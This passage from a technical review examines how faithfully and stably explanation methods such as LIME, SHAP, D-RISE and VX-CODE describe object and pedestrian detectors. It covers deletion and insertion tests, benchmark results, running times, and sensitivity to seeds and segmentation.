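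Suppose the head, torso and legs of the three-part pedestrian cover equal areas. LIME, SHAP and D-RISE all ranked the torso first, the head second and the legs last, so the test removes the parts in that order. The last column of the table shows the reverse order for comparison.

| Share removed | Torso, then head, then legs | Legs, then head, then torso |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| one third | 0.30 | 0.75 |
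| two thirds | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| everything | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.283 | 0.500 |

The deletion curve plots the target score against the share removed. To find the area under it, we average each pair of neighbouring scores, multiply each average by the step width, and add the results. For the first removal order, this gives (0.575 + 0.200 + 0.075) / 3 = 0.283.

Petsiuk and colleagues treat a low area as a sign of faithfulness because, if the score drops steeply, the top-ranked pixels must matter to the model. But the area means little without a comparison. In this example, a random order gives 0.383 on average, and the lowest possible area is 0.283.

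The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the parts in the same order, so a higher area is better. Here the score rises from 0.05 to 0.30, 0.75 and 0.85, and the area is 0.500. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which is 0.217 here.

Both tests use only each method's ranking of the parts. LIME, SHAP and D-RISE rank the parts in the same order here, so they get identical results, although SHAP gives the legs 0.092 and D-RISE gives them 0.425. An engineer therefore can't use a deletion test to find out how much each part contributes.

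Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a related measure, the minimum subset, which is the smallest number of top-ranked pixels whose removal changes the model's prediction. With a detection threshold of 0.5, removing the torso is enough to lose this pedestrian. In the opposite order, the test has to remove both the legs and the head to lose the detection. This measure is closer to what a braking rule receives, because boxes that score below the threshold never reach the rule.

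### Why the pointing game can reward the wrong map

The pointing game counts a hit if the hottest pixel of a heatmap lies inside the human-drawn box. The energy-based version measures the share of the heat inside the box. Neither version runs the detector again, so both measure agreement with the label.

The detector that relied on zebra stripes shows the difference. Its confidence was 0.90 on the full image, 0.80 with the woman covered and 0.30 with the stripes covered. Suppose it is 0.05 with both covered and the two regions have equal areas.

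| Heatmap | Deletion area | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes hottest, outside her box | 0.39 | miss |
| Woman hottest | 0.64 | hit |

If a detector relies on the background, a faithful map should highlight the background and so fail the pointing game, which checks whether the map's peak falls on the pedestrian. A map that highlights the pedestrian instead would pass, hiding the detector's fault, but it should score worse than the faithful map on the deletion test.

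Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, trained a detector with a fault of this kind. About 70% of the training images had a square marker just outside the upper-right corner of the object's box. The rest showed the same kinds of object with no markers or labels, so the detector learned to treat those objects as background. Its average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, was 83 on test images with the marker and 35 without it. A faithful heat map for this detector must therefore highlight some pixels outside the box. For this reason, Yamauchi and colleagues say that the pointing game measures localisation, not faithfulness, although they also cite their method's good results on it as support.

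### Keeping track of one pedestrian

The original deletion test was designed for classifiers and measures the score for a class. If an image shows two pedestrians, the pedestrian score would stay high after one is removed because the other is still visible, so a perfect map of the first would look unfaithful.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* defines D-Deletion, a version of the deletion test that counts only boxes that have the target's class and overlap the target enough. A second pedestrian's box therefore no longer keeps the score high. The paper tests D-Deletion on YOLOv8 detectors in two robot workspaces, one of them shared with people, and reports that it works when a scene contains several objects of the same class. Petsiuk and colleagues had already made a similar change by tracking their combined score for box and class, so the paper's main contribution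 is a formal definition with published code.

The score also determines whether the test detects errors in the box. *DExT* removed pixels while tracking the box's overlap with its original position and the distance it had moved. For Faster R-CNN, the maps meant to explain the box coordinates had large deletion areas, and the paper concludes that they were not faithful to the box. A car that estimates distance from box height needs this kind of test, because a map can explain the label "pedestrian" well without showing why the box is too short.

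### ODExAI: the two tests pick different winners

The three detector benchmarks described next compare methods related to LIME and KernelSHAP, along with methods that use the network's gradients or internal features. None of the benchmarks ran standard LIME or KernelSHAP.

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared D-RISE, D-CLOSE and G-CAME on two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, using two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC. D-CLOSE works much like D-RISE but hides image segments of several sizes, which makes it the closest of the three to LIME. G-CAME combines the network's internal feature maps with gradients, then multiplies the result by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) mask centred on the object.

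These are the results for Faster R-CNN on COCO:

| | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area | 0.912 | 0.867 | 0.718 |
| Deletion area | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.169 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.549 |
| Pointing game | 88.49% | 84.12% | 96.13% |
| Heat inside the box | 36.13% | 20.74% | 70.11% |

D-CLOSE scores best on insertion and deletion, while G-CAME scores best on both versions of the pointing game. Much of this difference probably comes from how the methods work. G-CAME's Gaussian reduces heat far from the object's centre, so the hottest pixel almost always lands in the box, regardless of which features the detector used. Det-LIME gained the same advantage by boosting central regions. D-CLOSE builds its map by hiding regions and recording the score, as a deletion test does. Nguyen and colleagues add that G-CAME relies on combined activations inside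 the network and may miss the exact features behind a decision.

An engineer who chose a method by its pointing-game score would therefore pick the one with the weakest evidence of faithfulness. The gap between D-CLOSE and D-RISE is less certain. On PASCAL VOC with YOLOX, D-CLOSE had an overall score of 0.676 and D-RISE had 0.672, but D-RISE had the lower deletion area.

The benchmark is small, and Nguyen and colleagues call it a toy experiment. They also point out that it lacks proper normalisation and suggest comparing each method with a deliberately poor baseline, like the random order in the three-part pedestrian example.

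For Faster R-CNN, ODExAI reports the same D-RISE insertion and deletion areas as Yamauchi and colleagues, to three decimals, on both COCO (0.867 and 0.152) and PASCAL VOC (0.783 and 0.206). ODExAI used 2,000 random masks and Yamauchi and colleagues used 5,000, which would normally produce slightly different results. The reason for the match is unclear, so it would be unwise to count the two sets of figures as independent measurements.

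### BSED against older methods

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared BSED, their approximation of Shapley values, with four other methods of explaining YOLOv5s detections, using a tenth of COCO's validation images.

| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Heat inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.496 | 21.5% |
| CRP | 0.177 | 0.461 | 16.6% |
| E2X | 0.094 | 0.330 | 13.1% |
| D-RISE | 0.035 | 0.636 | 20.5% |
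| BSED | 0.034 | 0.667 | 24.4% |

E2X, which approximates SHAP values over superpixels, is the closest method to SHAP or LIME in the comparison. It has the lowest insertion area of the five methods, although its deletion area is better than those of Grad-CAM and CRP, which passes credit backwards through the network. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that E2X's maps depend on where the superpixels fall, so the result may reflect the segmentation as much as the attribution. The result is a reason for caution about superpixel explanations of detectors, but one implementation tested on one detector doesn't show how well ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would perform.

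BSED's lead over D-RISE on deletion is tiny. It is not statistically significant for YOLOv5s (p = 0.361) or YOLOv3 (p = 0.172) on COCO, though it is for Faster R-CNN. Kuroki and Yamasaki explain that removing a few critical pixels often destroys the detection at once, so both methods' areas under the deletion curve are close to zero and can differ only slightly. On insertion, BSED's lead is significant in every comparison.

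The same two methods had much higher deletion areas on Faster R-CNN, 0.213 for D-RISE and 0.201 for BSED. A detector that tolerates missing pixels will keep a higher score under any ranking, so the higher areas don't mean that the explanations were six times worse. A car maker can therefore use deletion areas to compare explanations of one detector, but not to decide which of two detectors is easier to explain.

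Kuroki and Yamasaki also report that BSED, unlike D-RISE, gives values near zero to patches with no effect on the score. The deletion test does not detect this difference because it depends only on the order in which pixels are ranked. With one layer, BSED ranks pixels in the same order as D-RISE would from the same masks, because it only subtracts and divides by amounts that are the same for every pixel. The deletion areas are therefore almost equal, at 0.037 and 0.035.

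### VX-CODE: parts that matter together

Ranking parts by their separate contributions can miss combinations. Suppose the target score is 0.05 with only the head or only the torso visible, no better than for an empty image. With only the legs visible it is 0.10, and with the head and torso together it is 0.75. A method that tests each part alone would rank the legs first and miss the combined effect of the head and torso.

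Yamauchi and colleagues' VX-CODE scores patches jointly. To build an insertion map, it starts with an empty image, tries every available group of r patches, and keeps the group that gives the highest target score. It then repeats the search with those patches visible. With r = 1, it can find patches that work well with those already chosen, but its first patch can still be a poor choice. With r = 2, it would find the head and torso in the first step. For a deletion map, it starts with the full image and removes the group that lowers the score most.

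The number of groups grows quickly with r, so VX-CODE shortlists the 30 patches with the largest individual effect and stops testing groups once it has ranked a tenth of the patches. The shortlist saves time but brings back some of the original problem, since it may leave out two patches that have an effect only together.

On COCO with the detector DETR, VX-CODE's area under the insertion curve minus its area under the deletion curve was 0.851 when it chose single patches and 0.857 when it chose groups of three. On the same measure, D-RISE scored 0.690 and the best of the other methods scored 0.757. Most of VX-CODE's gain thus came from choosing each patch in the context of those already chosen, and larger groups added little.

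These results partly reflect how VX-CODE works. It selects patches by the same score that the tests measure, and it uses separate maps for the insertion and deletion tests. A low deletion area shows that VX-CODE found a small set of patches whose removal destroys the detection. It doesn't show that the Shapley values are wrong, because they average over all orders, while VX-CODE searches for the order that changes the score fastest.

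On 100 DETR detections, Yamauchi and colleagues compared VX-CODE with Shapley values estimated from 200 random samples. VX-CODE did better on both tests. This is the three benchmarks' most direct evidence about a plain Shapley ranking, but the estimates used few samples and the comparison favours VX-CODE for the reasons above.

Their detector with the planted marker exposes a weakness in the deletion test itself:

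| Aeroplane detections | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.014 | 0.680 |
| VX-CODE | 0.034 | 0.891 |

D-RISE has the better deletion area, but the paper's example heatmaps show that it highlighted only the marker. The detector needed both the marker and the aeroplane, so removing either one was enough to lose the detection, and a map that highlighted only the marker could score very well on deletion. The insertion test reveals the omission because the detection returns only when both are restored. Similarly, for the pedestrian detector that relies on kerbs, a low deletion area might come from a map that highlights the kerb and omits the person.

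VX-CODE's settings would also limit its use on distant pedestrians. For objects that fill 1% of the image or less, it divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each patch would be 80 by 45 pixels, so a pedestrian 68 pixels tall would fit into two or three of them, and the map couldn't separate her head from her torso. To save time, VX-CODE also ignores patches whose centres lie more than a seventh of the image's width or height beyond a small object's box, so it wouldn't show whether the detector relied on scenery further away.

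### Running times

The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h in the published times for computing one heatmap. The times come from different graphics processors, so only those from the same processor are comparable.

| Method | Processor | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CAME | Tesla T4 | 0.54 s | 7.5 m |
| D-CLOSE | Tesla T4 | 71.42 s | 990 m |
| D-RISE | Tesla T4 | 99.11 s | 1,380 m |
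| D-RISE | Tesla V100 | 47 s | 650 m |
| BSED | Tesla V100 | 174 s | 2,420 m |
| VX-CODE, pairs of patches | RTX A6000 | 96 s | 1,340 m |

The T4 times are for Faster R-CNN on COCO. BSED takes almost four times as long as D-RISE on the same processor because it repeats the sampling in each of its four layers. VX-CODE took 768 seconds before its two shortcuts cut the time to 96.

In the opening example, the software had 0.8 seconds for everything before the brakes had to take effect. Even G-CAME would take two thirds of that, and the others would finish long after the car had stopped or hit the pedestrian. These methods belong in the laboratory or in crash investigations, where Kuroki and Yamasaki reasonably argue that a few minutes per image are acceptable.

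### A LIME–SHAP system for vehicles

*A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) claims much shorter times for a system that combines LIME and SHAP. It reports 0.28 seconds with ResNet-18, 0.571 seconds with ResNet-50 and 3.889 seconds with SegNet, and describes this as suitable for on-board use. The car would travel 4, 8 and 54 m in those times.

The system first scores all features with LIME. It then computes SHAP values only for the k highest-ranked features, and blends the two:

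hybrid score = α × LIME score + (1 − α) × SHAP value

The other features keep their LIME scores. This saves time but gives up the property that distinguishes SHAP, which is that its scores add up to a required total. For the three-part pedestrian with α = 0.5 and k = 2, blending SHAP with the LIME fit that favoured closer copies gives 0.445 for the torso and 0.316 for the head, while the legs keep their LIME score of 0.106. The total is about 0.87 instead of the required 0.80. The blend isn't LIME's best-fitting line either, so neither method's guarantee applies.

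The short times are also hard to reconcile with how LIME works. With LIME's default of 1,000 altered copies, a small onboard computer would have to run the network once every 0.28 milliseconds to finish in 0.28 seconds. The system presumably uses far fewer copies, which would make the sampled scores less reliable.

The paper evaluated the system on KITTI, a collection of driving images, and on images from Melbourne. It measured IoU, accuracy, precision, recall, time and memory. The first four compare the model's output with human labels, so they measure how well the model recognises roads, vehicles and people, not whether the explanation is faithful. The paper nevertheless presents a rise in IoU from 0.75 to 0.7541 for ResNet-18 as an advantage of the hybrid method. A post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model, so any real gain in IoU must have come from something else.

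The paper also reports "explanation fidelity" of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.88 for the three networks, compared with 0.85, 0.82 and 0.84 for LIME alone. It defines this measure only in words, as how well explanations align with the model's decision-making. It gives no formula and describes no deletion or insertion test, so readers can't tell what a score of 0.90 means or repeat the measurement. It also gives 0.93 as ResNet-50's accuracy in one place and as its IoU in another, which is a further reason for caution.

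The system multiplies each hybrid score by the value of its feature and adds the results to the driving policy, so an unfaithful explanation could directly affect safety by changing what the car does. A developer would want evidence that the explanations are faithful before allowing this, and the paper doesn't provide any.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create images unlike any the detector was trained on, so the fill-value problem affects the test as well as the explanation.

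The second fill from the earlier example shows how. It changed only the scores for the torso alone and for the torso with the legs. SHAP still ranks the torso first, the head second and the legs last. The deletion area stays at 0.283 because the deletion test never produces either of those two copies. The insertion test includes the torso alone, which now scores 0.50 instead of 0.30, so the insertion area rises from 0.500 to 0.567. An engineer comparing the two results might think the second explanation is more faithful, although the ranking is identical.

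The problem is harder to notice when the explanation and the test use the same fill. BSED blacks out patches to build its map, and the deletion test then blacks out pixels to check it. If the detector reacts strangely to black patches, the same error will affect both the map and the test, so they will agree. Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the black fill with blurring and found nearly identical curves for VX-CODE. This makes it less likely that their results are due to an odd reaction to black patches, but a blurred torso is also unusual in a street scene.

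Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a stricter test for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They computed heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a uniform colour, and trained a new model on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on images with such patches, a loss of accuracy is more likely to come from the missing information. Several popular gradient methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

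However, the retrained model differs from the one the engineer wants to explain. Suppose she removes the zebra-crossing stripes from every image and retrains the detector that relied on them. The new detector can learn to recognise people by their outlines, and its accuracy may hardly fall. A heatmap that had correctly identified the stripes would then score poorly. The test measures whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks, but a detector can depend heavily on information that is also available elsewhere in the image.

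The shape of the removed area can also reveal where a pedestrian was. If a method always highlights the whole pedestrian, the altered images contain person-shaped grey patches, and the new detector can learn to find those. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method's maps score poorly even though they outlined every pedestrian perfectly.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. COCO contains 123,287 images, and at D-CLOSE's 71.42 seconds per heatmap, explaining one object in each image would take a single Tesla T4 about 102 days. The engineer would then have to train a new detector for each combination of method and share of pixels she wanted to test.

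## Whether the explanation stays the same

An engineer who explains the same pedestrian detection twice may get two different heatmaps. The cause can be a new random seed, a different division into superpixels, a small change in the image, or a different model or explanation method. The remedy depends on the cause, so the engineer needs to know how much each contributes.

### A new random seed

The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and in LIME it determines which superpixels each copy hides. A trained detector normally gives the same altered copy the same score every time, so the variation between runs comes from the choice of copies. If the target score were an exact sum of separate contributions from the superpixels, any large enough set of copies would produce the same coefficients. But detectors respond to combinations, such as a head and torso together,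 which LIME's linear model can't reproduce. Each random set contains these combinations in slightly different proportions, which shifts the coefficients.

The typical error of a coefficient can be calculated for a simple case, in which all copies count equally and each superpixel is visible half the time. If there are many more copies than superpixels, the standard error is about

2s / √n,

where n is the number of copies and s is the typical error of the fitted line on one copy. Halving the spread therefore takes four times as many copies.

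In an invented example, s is 0.2 and the coefficients of two superpixels settle at 0.05 and 0.04 after very many copies. The table assumes that the errors in the two coefficients are independent and that the detector takes 10 milliseconds per copy.

| Copies | Standard error | Chance that a run ranks the two in the wrong order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% | 10 s |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 13% | 40 s |
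| 16,000 | 0.003 | 1% | 160 s |

A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.30 would stay ahead of both in almost every run. Instability therefore mostly affects the middle and bottom of a ranking. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, found a similar pattern in tabular breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on one prediction, with 1,000 synthetic data points and five selected features per run. LIME picked only three features consistently, and their order varied between runs.

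LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which can make the problem much worse. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, consider an image with 20 superpixels and LIME's default width of σ = 0.25. A copy with half its superpixels hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with only one hidden gets about 10⁻⁷. Only about two random copies in 100,000 have at most one superpixel hidden, so a run with 1,000 copies will probably contain none. The penalty that LIME's regression places on large coefficients then far outweighs the sampled scores, so all the coefficients end up near zero and their order is unreliable.

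Tan and colleagues measured how much the 20 highest-ranked superpixels agreed across ten seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the average agreement was about 0.4 on the overlap measure that Garreau and Mardaoui used, where 1 means identical lists. Two runs therefore shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels.

These weights depend on how the software measures distance. Tan and colleagues count the hidden superpixels, but LIME's public image code uses cosine distance by default, which gives a half-hidden copy a weight of about 0.5. This may be one reason Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement, 0.889, between repeated runs of ordinary LIME. An engineer can't assume that either figure holds for her own detector, but she can measure the agreement by running LIME ten times.

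### Two indices for repeated runs

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two scores for such a test, both from 0 to 100.

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares every pair of runs and averages the share of selected features that the two have in common.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) computes a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap, and then averages over the features.

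The indices were tested on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. LIME kept seven of the model's 20 features, and each index was based on ten runs. With suitable settings, the explanations agreed across runs. With a poor choice of kernel width and penalty, LIME produced a different explanation each time, and the indices showed this instability. The calculation took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

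Both scores need a reference point. Two random sets of seven features out of 20 have 35% of their features in common on average, so a VSI of 35 is no better than chance. For ten superpixels out of 50, the chance level is 20.

The CSI is harder to interpret because using fewer copies spreads the coefficients out but also widens their confidence intervals. If the intervals have the correct width, two of them overlap more than 99% of the time, however few copies LIME used. A low CSI is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't mean the coefficients are precise. Visani and colleagues also caution that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly.

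### Repairs for LIME, and what they cost

The simplest repair is to use more copies, and S-LIME calculates how many. LIME often selects features one at a time, by adding the one most correlated with what the line hasn't yet explained. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up with a fresh set of copies. If the test gives a p-value of p instead of the required α, the software increases the number of copies from n to

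n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²,

where Z is the corresponding cut-off of the normal distribution. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and p = 0.20, it would need about 3,800 copies. The cost is computing time, which Tan and colleagues describe as a substantial increase. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, so Zhou, Hooker and Wang suggest setting an upper limit.

GLIME instead changes which copies LIME makes. One version, GLIME-Binomial, gives every copy the same weight but hides each superpixel with a probability of

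1 / (1 + e^(1/σ²)).

Most copies then resemble the original, so LIME no longer wastes computation on copies with almost no weight. Tan and colleagues prove that the method needs far fewer copies to approach the same explanation as LIME. At σ = 0.25, they report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

That last result may have little to do with the detector. At σ = 0.25, each superpixel in each copy has about a one in nine million chance of being hidden. With 400 copies of an image with 50 superpixels, there are only 20,000 chances, so the software would almost certainly hide nothing. The runs would then agree only because every copy was the original photograph. The method makes more sense with a wider kernel, since it hides about one superpixel in 50 at σ = 0.5 and about one in four at σ = 1. Tan and colleagues found that it needed fewer copies than LIME at these widths too.

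Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise instead of hiding superpixels, which avoids the choice of a fill value. However, the result describes how the detector responds to small disturbances. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a van hides the pedestrian's legs still has to test images with the legs hidden.

Tan and colleagues also found that LIME became more stable when they gave all copies equal weight. This takes no extra computing time, but the line then describes the detector's behaviour over all the altered copies, including nearly empty ones. *OptiLIME* treats this as a trade-off and looks for the most stable setting at which the line still fits the model well.

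BayLIME tries to stabilize LIME differently, using Bayesian regression to combine the sampled scores with a prior guess about the coefficients. A strong prior makes runs agree, but that agreement may come from the shared prior. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) focuses on the sampling step instead. It notes that purely random sampling sometimes leads to small, nearly uniform coefficients that identify no relevant region.

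### Why fixing the seed doesn't help accuracy

If an engineer fixes the random seed at 42, LIME hides the same superpixels in every run and returns the same heatmap. But the heatmap still contains the sampling error of that one set of copies. In the example above, LIME ranks two superpixels wrongly in 29% of runs with 1,000 copies. If the run with seed 42 is one of these, everyone who repeats the analysis with that seed will get the same wrong ranking, and a reviewer may take the agreement as confirmation.

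Recording the seed is good practice because it lets others reproduce the calculation. To find out how reliable the result is, the engineer has to repeat the calculation with different seeds and report how much the results vary.

DLIME, a version of LIME for tabular data, avoids random sampling by fitting its line to real training examples near the case being explained. Visani and colleagues point out that it can approximate the model badly where there are few examples. When that happens, repeated runs would all give the same poor explanation.

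### A different division into superpixels

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much the segmentation matters in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They applied LIME to a neural network that sorts scanned documents, using invoices, budgets and forms. They compared Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that group similar neighbouring pixels, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software placed around the text.

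| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between runs with different random copies, where 1 means the same order. Quickshift, LIME's default, did worst.

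The number of regions seems to explain much of the pattern in stability. With only 16 regions, LIME has few coefficients to estimate, and agreement fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues made the grid around the text boxes finer. They attribute the improvement partly to regions that match the structure of a document, but the plain grid was the most stable segmentation even though it ignores the content of the page. The text boxes had better insertion and deletion areas, so the plain grid was not the most faithful.

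Each agreement figure compares runs that share the same segmentation, so it measures sensitivity to the seed. A separate comparison varied the segmentation. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that networks use the codes as a shortcut. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. LIME with SLIC ranked it among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC tended to merge the small code with the surrounding background, which diluted its effect.

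This comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents by the text-box ranking. They don't report how often SLIC ranked a code first when the text boxes did not. Still, an engineer who used only SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in most of the 15.

The finding that fewer regions give more stable coefficients should also hold for a street scene, because it follows from the regression. The recommendation to use a few large regions transfers less easily, because a pedestrian can be much smaller than a region. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell of a 4 × 4 grid covers 129,600 pixels. A pedestrian 68 pixels tall and 27 wide covers about 1,800, or 1.4% of a cell. LIME might give that cell a very stable coefficient, but the coefficient would describe mostly road and buildings. Even with 50 equal regions, the pedestrian would fill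 less than 5% of one.

A street scene also has no direct counterpart to text boxes. The engineer could outline the pedestrian's head, torso and legs, the kerb and the nearby vehicles, and divide everything else into a few large regions. That would keep the number of coefficients low while separating the parts she wants to compare. But the explanation would then depend on her expectations, since LIME can't give a separate coefficient to a shadow she has left inside a larger region.

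### The next video frame

At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.46 m between frames. A pedestrian 25 m away grows from 68 to about 69 pixels tall, so the heatmap should change very little. If it changes more than that, either the explanation method or the detector may be responsible.

Visani and colleagues cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper for its findings on LIME's lack of robustness. The paper's measure, introduced earlier, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the image. If a sampling method such as LIME draws new random masks for each image, two explanations will differ even when the images are identical. As the second image approaches the first, the change in the explanation stays above zero while the change in the image shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. The engineer therefore has to use the same masks for both images or average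 each explanation over many seeds before computing the ratio.

The same caution applies to video. Suppose a superpixel on the pedestrian's torso gets an attribution of 0.10 in one frame and 0.07 in the next, each with a standard error of 0.013. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.018, so sampling alone could easily have produced it.

However, the explanation should sometimes change. If the engineer's target score falls from 0.85 to 0.60 between frames and the score with everything hidden stays at 0.05, exact Shapley values must add up to 0.80 in the first frame and 0.55 in the second. A heatmap that smoothed out this drop would hide the fault she is looking for.

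She can separate the two causes as follows:

1. She explains the first frame with several different seeds. The spread shows how much the explanation varies when the detector and the image stay the same.
2. She carries the superpixels over to the second frame, moving them with the pedestrian, so that each region covers the same part of the scene.
3. She hides the same regions in the same combinations in both frames, and compares the scores.

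Because the masks are now identical, LIME's coefficients can differ only if the detector's scores differ. If the scores barely change but ordinary LIME produced a very different heatmap, the seed or the segmentation was responsible. If the scores change sharply, the heatmap may accurately reflect an unstable detector. A more stable explanation method would then hide the problem, and the engineer should work on the detector instead.

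Engineers can also test explanations with larger edits to the image. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Fan and colleagues) studies how explanations of object detectors respond when objects are inserted or removed, or when the background changes. For example, an engineer could paste a parked car on the far side of the road. If the detector's scores for the altered copies stay the same, the explanation for the pedestrian should too.

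### Different models with similar accuracy

Retraining a detector can also change its explanations, even if its accuracy stays the same. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They left six pretrained image networks unchanged and added a small trainable part to each that turned its output into a rating. They trained this part ten times per network, with different random starting values and different divisions of the 1,367 images.

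LIME maps from the ten versions of the same architecture were similar, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. They agreed less on the highest-scoring regions. When Re Depaolini and Hasson kept only the top 5% of each map, the average overlap (IoU) was between 0.39 and 0.52. LIME maps from different architectures agreed only weakly. The superpixels didn't cause this, because they depend only on the image. Random differences between the ten versions are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers averaged each architecture's maps before comparing them.

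The agreement may be low because the networks use different information. Both VGG networks, for instance, predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the other four also captured something specific to authenticity. In that case, the maps could differ and still be faithful to their networks. But LIME fitted the networks only moderately well, with an average R² between 0.44 and 0.60, so some of the disagreement may come from LIME's own errors.

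The networks also differed in how well they performed, with predictions that correlated with the human ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63. The study probably understates how much retraining changes an explanation, because most of each network stayed fixed. A car maker that retrains a whole pedestrian detector changes far more of the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite earlier work in which networks with the same architecture but different seeds produced distinct explanations.

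When a manufacturer updates its detection software, a heatmap made for the old detector is evidence only about that detector, even if the new one detects the same share of pedestrians.

### Different methods on the same model

Explanation methods can give different answers about the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson combined all 60 of their models into one predictor and explained it with LIME and with a method that covers one square of the image at a time. LIME's linear model fitted the combined predictor fairly well, with an R² of 0.6 to 0.7, but the two methods' maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

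Two methods can disagree about the same detection and both be correct. For example, a detector might return 1 if a pedestrian's head or torso is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering only the head doesn't change the output, because the torso is still visible, and covering only the torso doesn't change it either. A method that covers one part at a time therefore gives both parts zero, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The first method measures the effect of losing a single part, whereas a Shapley value averages the effect of revealing a part over all the orders in which the parts can be revealed.

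An engineer with two conflicting heatmaps should therefore ask which one matches her question. If she wants to know whether the detector would miss a pedestrian when a van's mirror hides the head, covering the head is the more direct test. Averaging the two maps would give each part a score of 0.25, which doesn't answer either question.

### Is SHAP more stable than LIME?

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, found SHAP much more stable than LIME. They predicted the outcomes of manufacturing orders, hospital stays and loan applications, and explained each prediction ten times. For the ten most important features, SHAP's stability score was a perfect 1.00 throughout, while LIME's ranged from 0.20 to 0.81.

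This result is largely due to the type of model. Some of these tables had more than 1,000 features, far too many for software to list every coalition. But the predictions came from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and SHAP has a routine for trees that needs no random sampling. Velmurugan and colleagues don't name the SHAP variant they used, but the explanations agreed perfectly and each took less than a second, which suggests it was this one.

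That routine doesn't work on a neural network that detects pedestrians. For an image with 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP has to sample, so its values vary with the seed, as LIME's do. The three-part pedestrian gives a rough idea of how much. The head adds between 0.15 and 0.45 to the score, depending on the order in which the parts are added, with a standard deviation of 0.127. An estimate from 100 random orders would have a standard error of 0.013, and one from 400 orders about 0.006. KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders, but its error also shrinks only as the sample grows.

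LIME's explanations can be more stable than SHAP's when the model changes instead of the random seed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* found nearly identical LIME explanations across models. On its tables of house prices (eight features) and wine quality (11 features), two models had different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP, but in 3% or fewer with LIME.

Velmurugan and colleagues also tested faithfulness by changing the features each method ranked highest and measuring how far the prediction moved. Both methods scored low to moderate. SHAP's explanations were perfectly repeatable on these tables but usually only slightly more faithful than LIME's, and the researchers found no pattern linking stability to faithfulness.

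## Studies of pedestrian detectors

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers or general object detectors. A few studies have looked specifically at pedestrian detectors, and one of them used KernelSHAP.

### KernelSHAP over body parts

Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used body parts as superpixels in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*. A program called BodyPix divides a person into up to 24 parts, which the researchers merged into 14, 10 or 6. They explained the detections of RetinaNet50, a single-stage detector they trained on the EuroCity Persons collection of street scenes.

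Their target score multiplies the confidence by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two boxes share divided by the sum of their areas. Dice drops less than IoU when boxes don't match exactly. In the earlier example where hiding the legs made the box 30% too short, the IoU of 0.70 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.82. The target score therefore falls by 0.16 instead of 0.27, and the legs get less credit for their effect on the size of the box.

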